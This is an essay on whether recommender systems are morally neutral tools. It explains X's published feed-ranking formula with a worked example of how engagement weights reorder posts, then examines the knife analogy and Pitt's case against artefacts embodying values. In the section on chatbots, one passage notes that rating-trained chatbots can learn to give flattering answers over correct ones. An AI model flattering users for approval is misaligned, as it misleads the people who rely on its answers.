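# Whether recommender systems and similar technologies are morally neutral tools

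## How a recommender system chooses what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each person by predicting how that person will respond. Recommender systems pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a streaming site and the products on a shop's front page. People disagree about whether these systems are morally neutral tools. The neutrality thesis is that technological artefacts (things people make for a purpose, including software) carry no moral value themselves, so only people and their uses of artefacts can be judged morally. On this view, a feed is like a kitchen knife, which can cut bread or kill. Critics reply that some artefacts are value-laden, meaning that they promote, express or work against a moral value no matter who uses them. Much of the argument depends on who decides what inside a recommender system.

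*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces modern recommenders to the "collaborative filtering" systems of the 1990s. Most still work by finding patterns across users. For example, if people who enjoyed one film also enjoyed another, the system offers the second film to the next person who enjoys the first.

Companies usually keep their ranking code private. X, formerly Twitter, is the exception among the large social networks, so its "For You" feed is the best-documented example. X released the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A much larger release on 13 August included the numbers that set how much each kind of response counts, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

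### From thousands of posts to one feed

A platform holds too many posts to score them all for every visitor, so the system first gathers candidates. X's documentation (2026), updated in May, describes two main sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix retrieval searches posts from across the platform. It turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. To measure a match, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

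Next, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining candidate post, reply to it, repost it, click on it or follow its author. It also estimates the chance of unwelcome responses, such as muting the author or reporting the post. The May documentation lists fifteen kinds of response in all. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. Its main input is the user's past activity. It scores each candidate separately, so a post's predicted probabilities do not depend on which other posts are in the batch.

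The system then combines the predictions into a single number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top of the list. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated walk-through of the later code, the system scores a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. The extra 15 allow for posts that a final check may remove, for example as spam or gore.

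Finally, the platform logs what the user does. It uses the log as history for the next round of predictions and as training data. Training automatically adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn inputs into predictions, so that the predictions fit the recorded responses more closely. Retraining repeats this with newer records.

### Two posts and one weight

Suppose two posts could go at the top of one user's feed. The model gives post A a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. For post B, the chances are 0.05 and 0.04. Perhaps A is a pleasant photograph and B is a remark that starts arguments. The engineers have set the weight of a like at 1 and must pick a weight for replies.

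| Weight of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | A |
| 5 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | tie |
| 10 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 | B |

The order reverses when the reply weight passes 5, where 0.20 + 0.01w equals 0.05 + 0.04w. The user, the posts and the model's predictions are the same in every row.

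The last row uses the same ratio as X's code, which gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* takes its title from the first of these weights. They give A 0.15 and B 0.225, half the scores in the table, and B still comes first because only the ratio between the weights affects the order. X's system then adjusts these scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. If B is its author's second post in the feed, its score falls to about 0.14 and A comes first.

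As the walk-through explains, the weight for a report multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report the post. The formula contains no count of past reports, so it does not support the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing 234 by 0.5 because a report has a weight of −234. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the total, so some of the difference between weights corrects for rarity. A high weight on replies therefore does not prove that X's engineers value a reply ten times as much as a like. The engineers still choose how much to correct for rarity, and the table shows what can depend on that choice.

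### Proxies, feedback loops and A/B tests

The ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build a recommender system to maximize. In this design, it is the weighted sum, apart from the later adjustments. The sum combines forms of engagement, which means recorded responses such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement serves as a proxy for something harder to measure, such as benefit to the user. Ziv Epstein, a researcher who has studied X's feed, says in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that engagement is popular because it "is easy to measure".

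Replies are an imperfect proxy for what people value, because people reply to posts that infuriate them as well as to posts they enjoy, and the log records a reply either way. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values they reported in a survey. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but users engaged most clearly with posts at odds with their values when they replied. The researchers gathered their data in September and October 2024, before the current code, and observed feeds without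 altering them, so the study cannot establish on its own that the weight on replies caused the mismatch.

However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has said much the same. He told users that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to win responses. X responded by changing a weight. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company began to favour posts from people who follow the user and whom the user follows back. Bier described a 15x boost to the reply predictor for friends' posts and said that it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change in the published code is smaller. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. That is still enough to reorder the two posts above. If A comes from such a friend, it scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01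 = 0.30 and beats B's 0.225. Bier also said that the feed no longer favours replies, but for posts by anyone other than these friends, a predicted reply still had ten times the weight of a predicted like.

Anger can build up in this way because the system runs in a feedback loop, in which its choices shape the behaviour it then learns from. When a user replies to an irritating post, the system logs the reply and raises its estimate that the user will reply to similar posts. Those posts then rank higher in the feed, which gives the user more chances to reply. Whether the loop also changes what people want is a separate question. The loop can also keep a post from being shown, because a post that nobody sees gets no responses, which leaves the model with little evidence that anyone would like it. X's engineers partly addressed this with code that can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views,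 by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed.

To decide whether a change is an improvement, engineers commonly run an A/B test. They randomly assign users to two groups, change the system for only one group, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the change had an effect. The test's designers choose which results to compare. If they compare minutes of viewing, the version with more minutes wins, whether or not users are glad they spent that time. X's published code supports a related kind of experiment. It can sort each pairing of a post and a viewer into one of a hundred fixed groups and withhold the post from a chosen share of them, which is zero by default.

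Companies revise their proxies often. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of the formula that Twitter published in 2023, found no sign that the company was predicting whether users would pause on a post. The institute approved, arguing that rewarding pauses amplifies trashy material that people cannot help staring at. By August 2026 the code gave a small positive weight, 0.004, to each predicted second of viewing. In October Musk described new models to predict viewing time and identify posts that people read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The older weights have changed too. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the public code from about the start of December, puts the weight on "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. The weight on a like rose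 from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty fell slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79 times.

### What engineers choose, what training sets and what users supply

X says its engineers have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its system, repeating wording it used in January. A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer defines because it seems relevant, such as the number of links in a post. A heuristic is a rule of thumb written into the code. Someone reading the sentence quickly could take it to mean that engineers no longer influence what people see and that the data now determines it.

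The rest of the documentation does not support that claim. It lists a dozen filters, a penalty for repeated authors and a separate adjustment for posts from strangers, and engineers wrote all of these by hand. The August code also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with a comment quoting the relevant statute. X's claim may well be accurate about how the model judges relevance, but engineers still choose the objective, including which responses to predict and how much weight to give each one. They also choose the data, the type of model and the rules that apply before and after scoring.

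Training fits the model's parameters to a very large number of past responses. The model then uses those parameters to estimate, for example, that post B has a 0.04 chance of a reply from this user. No engineer chooses that number, and reading the code will not explain it. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, said in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code released in January is less transparent than it might seem at first, since earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts and a trained model now controls the selection. Researchers who spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) were also disappointed. X has since published its weights and a small pre-trained version of the model, which answers part of the complaint.

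Users supply their responses, the lists of accounts they follow and the words they mute. Creators write the posts with the ranking in mind. Mick goes through each release of the code and tells readers what now earns points. X's engineers respond in turn, and in November they added labels for posts that fish for replies. X's description says a labeled post gets no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that the last switch needed for this was on.

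Designers decide where the boundary between these roles lies. On X, the company's engineers set the ranking weights, but Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system in which users state how much weight to give various values, and the software ranks posts accordingly. In controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people, users were able to create feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and those feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

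### Search engines, advertising and chatbots

A search engine also gathers, scores and ranks candidates, and it can learn from clicks. The main difference is that the user has to ask for something. Stray and colleagues add that search results tend to be much less personalized than recommendations.

Targeted advertising closely resembles recommendation, since the system picks an advertisement for each person by predicting a response, often a click or a purchase. Many services funded by advertising use one recommender for content and another for advertisements, with different objectives. The two can still affect each other. On X, for example, the software that inserts advertisements may move ordinary posts after ranking so that each advertisement appears next to suitable material.

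Chatbots trained on user ratings share this structure, though less obviously. People rate a chatbot's answers, for instance with a thumbs up or down. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Like engagement, ratings can be a poor proxy for quality, because people may rate a flattering answer above a correct one. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot composes its answers.

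## The neutral-tool view and the knife analogy

People who call a feed, a gun or a hammer "just a tool" may be making a claim about the artefact itself, about who deserves the blame when something goes wrong, or about what it takes for something to go wrong. Speakers often shift between these claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

### Four claims behind the word "neutral"

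At least four claims go by the name of neutrality:

- The strong thesis: no artefact can embody a moral value. A single artefact that embodies one would refute it.
- The cancelling claim: artefacts can embody values, but the good and bad values in each artefact balance out. An artefact whose values lean one way would refute it.
- The blame claim: when people come to harm through an artefact, only its users are to blame. A case in which a designer, maker or seller shares the blame would refute it.
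- The bad-user claim: an artefact has bad effects only if its users are wicked or ignorant. Harm caused by well-meaning users who understood what they were doing would refute it.

*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) states the strong thesis as the claim that technological artefacts necessarily do not embody moral values. This matches how defenders of the thesis word it. Joseph Pitt, who has argued for it at most length, holds that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values". One counterexample would refute this claim, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that no prime number can be even.

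A counterexample to the strong thesis need not be real. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, recounts the best-known one, in which the New York planner Robert Moses allegedly made the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses in order to keep Black passengers away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. But if somebody could build such a bridge, and it would embody a racist value, then the strong thesis is false whatever Moses did. Its defenders have to say that even a bridge designed for that purpose would embody no value.

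Critics of the strong thesis can grant that hammers and kitchen knives are neutral, since a single artefact that is not neutral would refute the thesis. For the same reason, no number of neutral knives can prove it. A city bench with spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping on it may well refute the thesis, but we would still have to examine video feeds to determine whether they are value-laden.

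The claim that an artefact's good and bad values cancel out requires some way of weighing values against each other. Heyndels doubts that such weighing makes sense, and doubts that the values would cancel in every case even if it did, since that would be a remarkable coincidence. An artefact with good and bad sides also differs from one with neither, as a medicine with side effects differs from a sugar pill.

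Even if technology is neutral, it does not follow that developers are blameless for its bad consequences, although people often present it as if it did. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a customer who has just announced a plan to stab a neighbour. The shopkeeper is partly to blame even if the knife is neutral. Heyndels notes that developers can use the claim that technology is neutral to evade responsibility for bad consequences. The shopkeeper's case shows that, even if the claim were true, they would need a further argument to show that they are not responsible.

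The bad-user claim is about causes, not blame. The philosopher David Morrow has argued against it by describing technologies that lead well-meaning people to act badly.

### Boxing lessons, swords and idols

The comparison between a powerful technique and a weapon is more than two thousand years old, and the writers who passed it on were less sure of it than the people who repeat it now.

One early version comes from Plato's *Gorgias* (translated in 1925), a dialogue about rhetoric, or persuasive speaking. Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he has persuaded patients to take medicine or undergo surgery after their own doctors had failed, and that in any city a trained speaker could beat a doctor to the post of physician. But he also says that if a man learns boxing and then hits his father and mother, nobody should hate his trainer, who taught him to fight enemies and wrongdoers.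 Likewise, he argues, teachers of rhetoric are not wicked, "nor is the art either guilty or wicked on this account" (Perseus Digital Library). He says only the person who misuses the skill deserves hatred, exile or death. Although rhetoric is a skill and not an artefact, Gorgias makes two of the claims above, since he clears both the art and the people who teach it.

Socrates replies with an argument that few modern readers will accept. He gets Gorgias to agree to teach justice to any student who does not already understand it. Socrates then argues that a person who has learnt justice is just, as a person who has learnt building is a builder, and that a just person never wishes to do wrong. It follows that no trained speaker would misuse rhetoric, which contradicts Gorgias's earlier remarks about speakers who do. Polus, another character, protests that Gorgias only gave way because he was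 ashamed to admit that he might not teach justice.

In *Gorgias' Defense*, Barney finds weaknesses that do not depend on the idea that knowing justice makes people just. Boxing students so rarely go home and beat their parents that the picture is comic, and this rarity is plausibly why nobody blames their trainers. People misuse rhetoric often enough that Gorgias answers the complaint before anyone makes it. He also weakens his defense by telling prospective students that rhetoric will make the doctor their slave, then assuring everyone that he teaches it only for just use. Barney compares this assurance to the hurried warning at the end of a car commercial not to drive like the driver in it.

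Gorgias could answer that he gives his students no new reason to do wrong. Barney responds with a case from another of Plato's dialogues, the *Republic*, where the speakers agree that a man should not return borrowed weapons to a friend who has since gone mad. Returning them would give the friend the means to hurt people without giving him any new wish to do so. The case is a direct counterexample to the blame claim, whether or not weapons embody values.

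The sword version of the knife analogy comes from Letter 87 of *Seneca's Epistles*, in which Seneca, a first-century Roman Stoic, considers whether riches are a good thing. He writes that some people say riches injure nobody and that the harm comes from a man's own folly or his neighbour's wickedness, just as "a sword by itself does not slay". Seneca attributes this argument to others, although the line looks like his own opinion when read out of context. He says he prefers the reasoning of Posidonius, an earlier Stoic, who held that riches do no evil of themselves but still cause it, because "they goad men on so that they are ready to do evil".

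Seneca distinguishes two kinds of cause. An efficient cause necessarily produces harm at once, while an antecedent cause works earlier, on the person who goes on to do the harm. Coins in a chest, for example, can make their owner proud and shameless, and he then does things he would not have done when he was poor. On this account, an object can help to bring about harm without acting.

Seneca admits that virtue is also an antecedent cause of trouble, because many people become unpopular for their wisdom or their justice. Provoking a bad reaction is therefore not enough to condemn a thing. This matters for feeds, since an accurate report of an injustice will make readers angry, and so will a post written only to annoy them. Seneca looks instead at what a thing does to the person who has it, and says that riches breed arrogance while real goods give confidence. He judges mixed things by whichever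 part is larger, and calls a thing an "advantage" if it contains more usefulness than annoyance. People who hold the cancelling claim would have to say that the two parts are always equal.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas discusses sword-making in a part of his *Summa Theologiae* about women's clothes, available on New Advent as *Question 169. Modesty in the outward apparel*. He begins with a claim close to the neutral-tool view, that vice lies in people who use outward things immoderately and not in the things themselves. When he considers whether people who make ornaments sin, he distinguishes products by how people can use them and how they mostly do. He says that makers of idols sin because nobody can use an idol without sin, but makers of swords and arrows do not, because people can use weapons for good or for evil. If people mostly put a product to an evil use, he says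 that the craft is not unlawful in itself but that the government should stamp it out, citing Plato as his authority.

Aquinas, then, treats only the sword the way the knife analogy treats everything. He would also let a government ban a product even if its makers have done nothing wrong. A recommender system is plainly not an idol, since people use one harmlessly every day. But harmless uses are not enough to place it with the sword, because for Aquinas that depends on what people mostly do with it.

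### Hammers, algorithms and a shared dinner

In modern politics, the best-known version is the slogan of the American National Rifle Association, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Heyndels quotes two others. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly called technology "basically neutral" and compared it to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry extended the idea to software in 2018: "No object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself." Her examples were GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas, and pop music, which torturers have played on repeat. Both show that people can use one invention for very different ends, but in both a person decides on the act. The driver chooses the destination, and the torturer chooses the song. The examples do not cover the harder case of a system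 that itself selects what happens next.

Platform executives have made a subtler argument. In *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister then in charge of Facebook's global affairs, objected to films and books that portray people as "powerless victims" of manipulative machines. The full essay, republished by SmartCompany, compares a feed to a dinner that a couple makes together. One partner buys only food that he or she would be happy to eat, and the other decides what to cook from it. Clegg argues that users likewise supply a feed with friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm puts the results in order.

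Clegg defends a diluted blame claim rather than the strong thesis. He holds that users carry a good part of the responsibility for what they see. He also writes that Facebook's decision makers set the algorithm's parameters, that the company lowers the ranking of clickbait, sensational health claims and posts that fact checkers have found false, and that it aims to show people what they will find most meaningful. In saying this, he is claiming that the feed promotes good things, which is a claim about its values.

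He also points out that messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal carry plenty of bad and polarizing material without any ranking algorithm. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ranking is the only source of such material, but it leaves open whether ranking adds to it. Similarly, the fact that people murdered each other before there were guns doesn't show that guns make no difference to the number of murders.

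### The analogy as an argument

Set out in steps, the knife analogy runs like this:

1. A knife is neither good nor bad, and only what people do with it can be judged.
2. This is so because a knife has many uses, its user chooses each act, the user can foresee the effect, the knife does nothing between uses, and it does not change what the user wants.
3. A recommender system is like a knife in these ways.
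4. So a recommender system is neither good nor bad, and only what people do with it can be judged.

Four of the five features in the second step concern control. They explain why it is usually right to blame the person holding a knife, so they support the blame claim much better than the strong thesis. If Pitt is right that nobody can find values by examining an artefact, a system might lack all five features and still embody no value. But most people who use the analogy want to know who is responsible for what a feed does, so the third step is the one to test.

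#### Many uses

Ranking software is at least as versatile as a knife, since engineers can build a system around almost any quantity they can measure. People who scroll through a feed also have their own purposes, such as following the news or passing the time.

However, the company uses the ranking system to make feeds, and the person with the phone uses the resulting feed. Most of the versatility belongs to the company, whose engineers have already picked a ranking objective by the time the person opens the app. In the earlier example of two posts, the weight on replies determined which came first, and the reader had no part in setting it.

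The word "knife" likewise covers different design choices. A butter knife has a blunt blade with a rounded end. A combat knife has a sharp point, and often a guard that stops the hand from slipping forward in a thrust. A person could spread butter or injure somebody with either, but a school would not put combat knives in its canteen, because the two shapes make different acts easy. Someone who knows nothing about a knife's owner can therefore predict something about how it will be used from its shape.

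Someone who believes in neutral tools can answer that a combat knife is not bad just because it is designed for fighting, since a soldier may use it in a just cause. That is right, but someone who gives this answer no longer holds that everything depends on the user. "Recommender system" is a general term like "knife", and the ranking objective corresponds to the shape of the blade. A feed that promotes posts predicted to get replies and a feed that follows weights set by its users are both recommender systems, but it would be odd to expect one moral verdict to fit both.

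Weapons can differ in whom they give power to. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* compares swords with guns in seventeenth-century Japan. Members of the upper class learned to fight with swords from childhood, and their superior skill supported aristocratic rule. But an untrained person with a gun could kill a samurai. The essay tentatively suggests that the government collected guns and took control of gunmakers because it feared this. Aquinas put swords and arrows in one class because people can use either well or badly, but he did not ask who gains power over whom when a weapon becomes common.

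#### Choosing each act

A kitchen knife cuts when somebody moves it. In a feed, the user decides to open the app and keep scrolling, but the system picks the posts. The user's responses influence the selection, but they aren't instructions, since someone who replies to a post to correct it hasn't asked for more posts like it.

Clegg's dinner analogy handles this better than the knife analogy, because the cook makes some of the decisions. But it assumes that the shopper chose the ingredients, and that has become less true of feeds. In 2021 he wrote that a Facebook feed consisted mainly of posts from the friends, pages and groups that the user had picked. In November 2025, SpaceDaily reported that a federal judge had rejected the US government's claim that Facebook's owner, Meta, held a monopoly. The judge found that content from friends accounts for only 17% of the time Americans spend on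 Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* dates the figures to January 2025 and says that AI recommendations now supply most of the rest. The figures count friends' posts, so they may leave out posts from some pages and groups that people chose to follow. Even so, a large share of what users see now comes from sources they did not choose.

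The same ruling also gives the neutral-tool view some support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court concluded that Meta had moved towards strangers' videos in response to what consumers preferred, and did not accept that the move had made the apps worse. If people prefer what a platform selects to what they would have chosen themselves, they may have little to complain about. But the court was deciding a competition case. The knife analogy requires the user to choose, and people can enjoy what a platform shows them without having chosen it.

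#### Foreseeing the effect

Anyone who has used a knife knows roughly what it will do, but a person who replies to a post cannot know how the reply will change next week's feed. Few of X's users could have guessed how heavily its formula weighted replies. Clegg concedes that users do not see the algorithm at work and have limited insight into why a post appears or how to change the selection. He adds that the couple making dinner understand what they are putting in and getting out, while users of a feed do not.

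Many ordinary products have effects that their users cannot foresee. Patients, for example, cannot predict a medicine's side effects by looking at the tablet. People expect the manufacturer to investigate and print a warning, and they do not put all the blame on the patient. The user's ignorance therefore moves some of the responsibility to whoever was in a better position to know. The designers of learning systems may not be able to foresee the effects either, which raises a separate problem.

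#### Doing nothing between uses

Unlike a knife in a drawer, a recommender system keeps changing when someone isn't using it, as other people's responses come in and engineers revise the weights, so the same person can tap the same button on two different days and get different results.

A recommender system's ongoing activity affects the question of who is acting, though it is not sinister in itself. A thermostat also works while the household sleeps. The company that made a knife may have finished its part years before a cook cuts a finger with it, whereas the company behind a feed is running the system when it shows something harmful and could change it that afternoon. The company therefore seems to share in the use of the system rather than being only its maker.

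#### Leaving the user's wants alone

Posidonius's objection creates some doubt even about weapons. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service, in a non-combat role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Miller compares this with the experience of Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. Canada found the power intoxicating and came to believe that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Carrying a gun seems to have changed what Canada wanted but had little effect on what Miller wanted, so a weapon's effect on people's desires evidently depends on who they are and where they live.

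Unlike a gun, a recommender system can influence what people want, because it repeatedly selects what they see and adjusts the selection to their responses. If what it shows them changes what they want (a preference shift), their choices are no longer a starting point independent of the system. In *Nick Clegg's Meta morality* (2025), a review of Clegg's book *How to Save the Internet*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock argues that he accepts part of this. On her reading, he allows that long contact with the internet can create new preferences, as anyone whose company depends on selling advertisements must. He is relaxed about this because he trusts people to step back from their impulses, ask whether they approve of them, and refuse to act on those they don't.

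Philosophers call the impulse a first-order preference and the approval or disapproval a second-order one. A man may want to keep watching and also wish that he did not want to. Stock objects that second-order preferences are no more reliable than the impulses they are supposed to correct, unless we have some account of what a good human life is. That seems too strong. Someone who regrets watching three hours of videos has learned something about those hours, even without a theory of the good life. A more practical difficulty is that a system trained on viewing time records the three hours but not the regret. According to Clegg, Facebook does survey some users about whether posts were worth their time and uses the answers in ranking. Second-order preferences can therefore affect a feed, but only if its designers provide a way for them to do so.

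Neither Stock nor Clegg measures how much feeds change what people want. If the effect is tiny, the knife analogy holds on this point.

### The defence from users' control

Defenders of the neutral-tool view can accept much of this and still reply that users have more control than the comparison with knives suggests. Users can leave, choose whom to follow, and train their feeds by hiding what they dislike and rewarding what they like. Defenders can add that we hold drivers responsible for where they drive, even though drivers do not understand their engines either.

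Clegg's essay partly supports the reply. He announced that users would be able to pick favourite friends and pages to rank higher in their feeds, and to switch more easily to a chronological feed, which turns off algorithmic ranking. He also mentioned a tool that explains why a post has appeared. A person who knows about these controls and doesn't use them has made a kind of choice. People also use the same service in quite different ways, which would be hard to explain if they were all helpless.

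Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* answers that Clegg assumes everyone to be rational. The defence doesn't need that assumption, since people can be responsible for what they do with a knife without being perfectly rational. But it does need controls that work for ordinary people who are tired or in a hurry, and each of the three controls has limits. Leaving means giving up the whole service, like giving up knives altogether, and can mean losing touch with friends who stay. Choosing whom to follow has less effect as recommendations from strangers fill more of the screen. Training a feed works only if the system interprets signals as the user meant them, and it may treat an angry reply as a sign of interest. Clegg admits that the switch to a chronological feed "hasn't always been easy to find".

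Clegg also describes a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking that favoured friends and family over pages, after which people spent 50 million fewer hours a day on the site. He offers this as proof that Facebook will give up revenue to improve its users' experience, and perhaps it is. It also means that one decision about the ranking objective changed the habits of a great many people who had not touched their settings.

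The more this defence relies on good controls, the more it depends on judging the system's design, which is awkward for anyone who wants to call the system neutral. Suppose one feed has a clear switch that turns ranking off and an honest explanation beside every post, while another feed hides both. If users' control excuses a platform, the platform with the first feed has a better excuse because of how engineers designed that feed.

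Users' control over their feeds also does little for people who don't use the app. A man may enjoy the rumours his feed shows him about a neighbour who has never opened it. Clegg accepts that individuals' free choices can add up to collective harm, and calls for ground rules for that reason.

### Harari's knife that decides for itself

The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejected the analogy at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. A knife is a tool, he said, and its owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it. He described AI as "a knife that can decide by itself" which of the two to do, and called it an agent, meaning something that can learn, change and make decisions on its own (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

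Harari was talking about AI in general, including systems that might run companies or file lawsuits, and his description fits some systems better than others. How well it fits a recommender system depends on what counts as deciding. In a weak sense, a system decides if it selects an outcome and no person makes that particular selection. Ranking software does this billions of times. In a stronger sense, deciding includes choosing what to aim at. The example of salad and murder requires the stronger sense, because those are different ends, not two ways of reaching the same one. A ranking system of the kind X has published does not decide in this sense, because engineers give it an objective and it has no way to consider whether replies are worth having.

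So a recommender system seems to be an agent only in the weak sense in which a thermostat is also one. If the knife analogy could fail only for artefacts that are agents in the stronger sense, the criticisms above would not apply to recommender systems.

The knife analogy can fail whether or not a technology is an agent. A landmine goes off without its owner choosing the victim, or even knowing that there is one. Cigarettes change what smokers want, and Posidonius thought that money could corrupt its owner. None of these artefacts is an agent, but each takes over or interferes with something that a knife leaves to the person holding it. A ranking system does this when it selects which posts a user sees, and it may do so again if the selection changes what the user wants.

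The word "decide" can also mislead, because if the knife itself decided, its maker and user might both seem blameless. The neutral-tool view puts the whole decision in the user's hands, which leaves out the people who chose the ranking objective. Treating the machine as an independent decision-maker leaves them out too. Clegg has every reason to defend those people, but he still acknowledges their role. He writes that readers should not credit "the algorithm" with too much independent judgment, because it operates by rules that people put in place.

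## Whether values can be part of an artefact

Engineers write ranking rules to achieve particular aims, such as more replies or fewer insults. Whether those aims become part of the system is a separate question. The philosopher Joseph Pitt thinks that values can motivate people to make something but can't be found in anything they make. His argument is the fullest defence of the strong thesis that no artefact can embody a moral value.

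### Pitt's challenge to find the value

Pitt made his case in a 2014 chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. He defines a value as an "endorsement of a preferred state of affairs", by a person or a group, that motivates action. Someone who values honesty, for instance, prefers to be honest and usually behaves accordingly. Pitt applies this definition to Robert Moses's low bridges on Long Island. The plans for a bridge give the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees only numbers there, and nothing about them shows that one is a prejudice and the other is ordinary engineering. The finished bridge consists of bricks, stones and pavement, and Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh if they are in there too.

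Miller sets the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. An artefact embodies values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's argument depends largely on his definition of a value as an endorsement. Only people can endorse anything, so by this definition a bridge cannot have a value, whatever anybody finds in its plans. Pitt says that winning by definition would be cheating, but he never quite avoids it. Heyndels points out that a value is what somebody endorses, not the endorsement itself. A bridge may work against fairness even though it cannot endorse it.

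Pitt mainly defends the claim about triviality. Everyone who works on an artefact makes decisions, and every decision draws on values such as economy, elegance or safety. By the time a product has gone through bidding, design, manufacture and marketing, so many values have gone into it that he thinks picking one out would be arbitrary. Moses may have wanted to keep people from the beaches, but any values in the road would be those of many people, and Pitt asks who can tell which are Moses's.

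This is unconvincing, because some wishes affect the result more than others. Suppose forty people design a park bench. Thirty-nine of them care about timber, drainage and price, and one adds spikes to stop homeless people from sleeping on it. The spikes will do that whatever the other designers valued. We can find out which wishes shaped the bench by looking at what it does.

### What people can learn by examining an artefact

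Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. To show that an artefact's values need not be identifiable, Miller describes a blind woman who admires great archers but cannot recognise one, even though the archer still embodies excellence. Miller adds that values in technology often work so well because people overlook them, as with the bars that divide a bench into seats too short to sleep on.

Heyndels thinks neither example succeeds. The blind woman could learn a good deal from how the archer talks or how long each shot takes, and other people could identify what she could not. Overlooked values are hard to identify, but a counterexample to Pitt would need one that is impossible to identify.

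Miller also argues that people can read some values directly from a design. The designers of a computer game that teaches girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values in their documents. A danger sign conveys safety through its wording, its shape and the way it reflects headlights. Heyndels replies that Pitt can accept all this and still say that metal and paint are indifferent to safety and that people supply the meaning.

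Heyndels nevertheless rejects Pitt's claim that nobody can identify values from artefacts, for a different reason. Pitt looks for values among colours, weights and sizes, as if an artefact were only a physical object. But a physicist could describe every atom of a broken hammer without mentioning that it is broken. To say that it is broken, we need to know its function, meaning what it is for or what it does. People often discover functions empirically. Biologists work out what an organ does for an animal, and historians examine records to learn what a builder intended. Heyndels argues that if researchers can identify an artefact's functions, they can identify the values that go with them.

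This answers the challenge about the arrow on the plans. We can learn little from the height of an overpass until we know how tall the buses were and who rode them, and then we may learn a lot. Likewise, the weight that X's code gives to a predicted reply is just a number until we know the scoring formula and what people tend to reply to. In Heyndels's example, which is also about Twitter, someone who cannot program could not tell from the code whether it boosts the owner's posts, but the fact is still identifiable.

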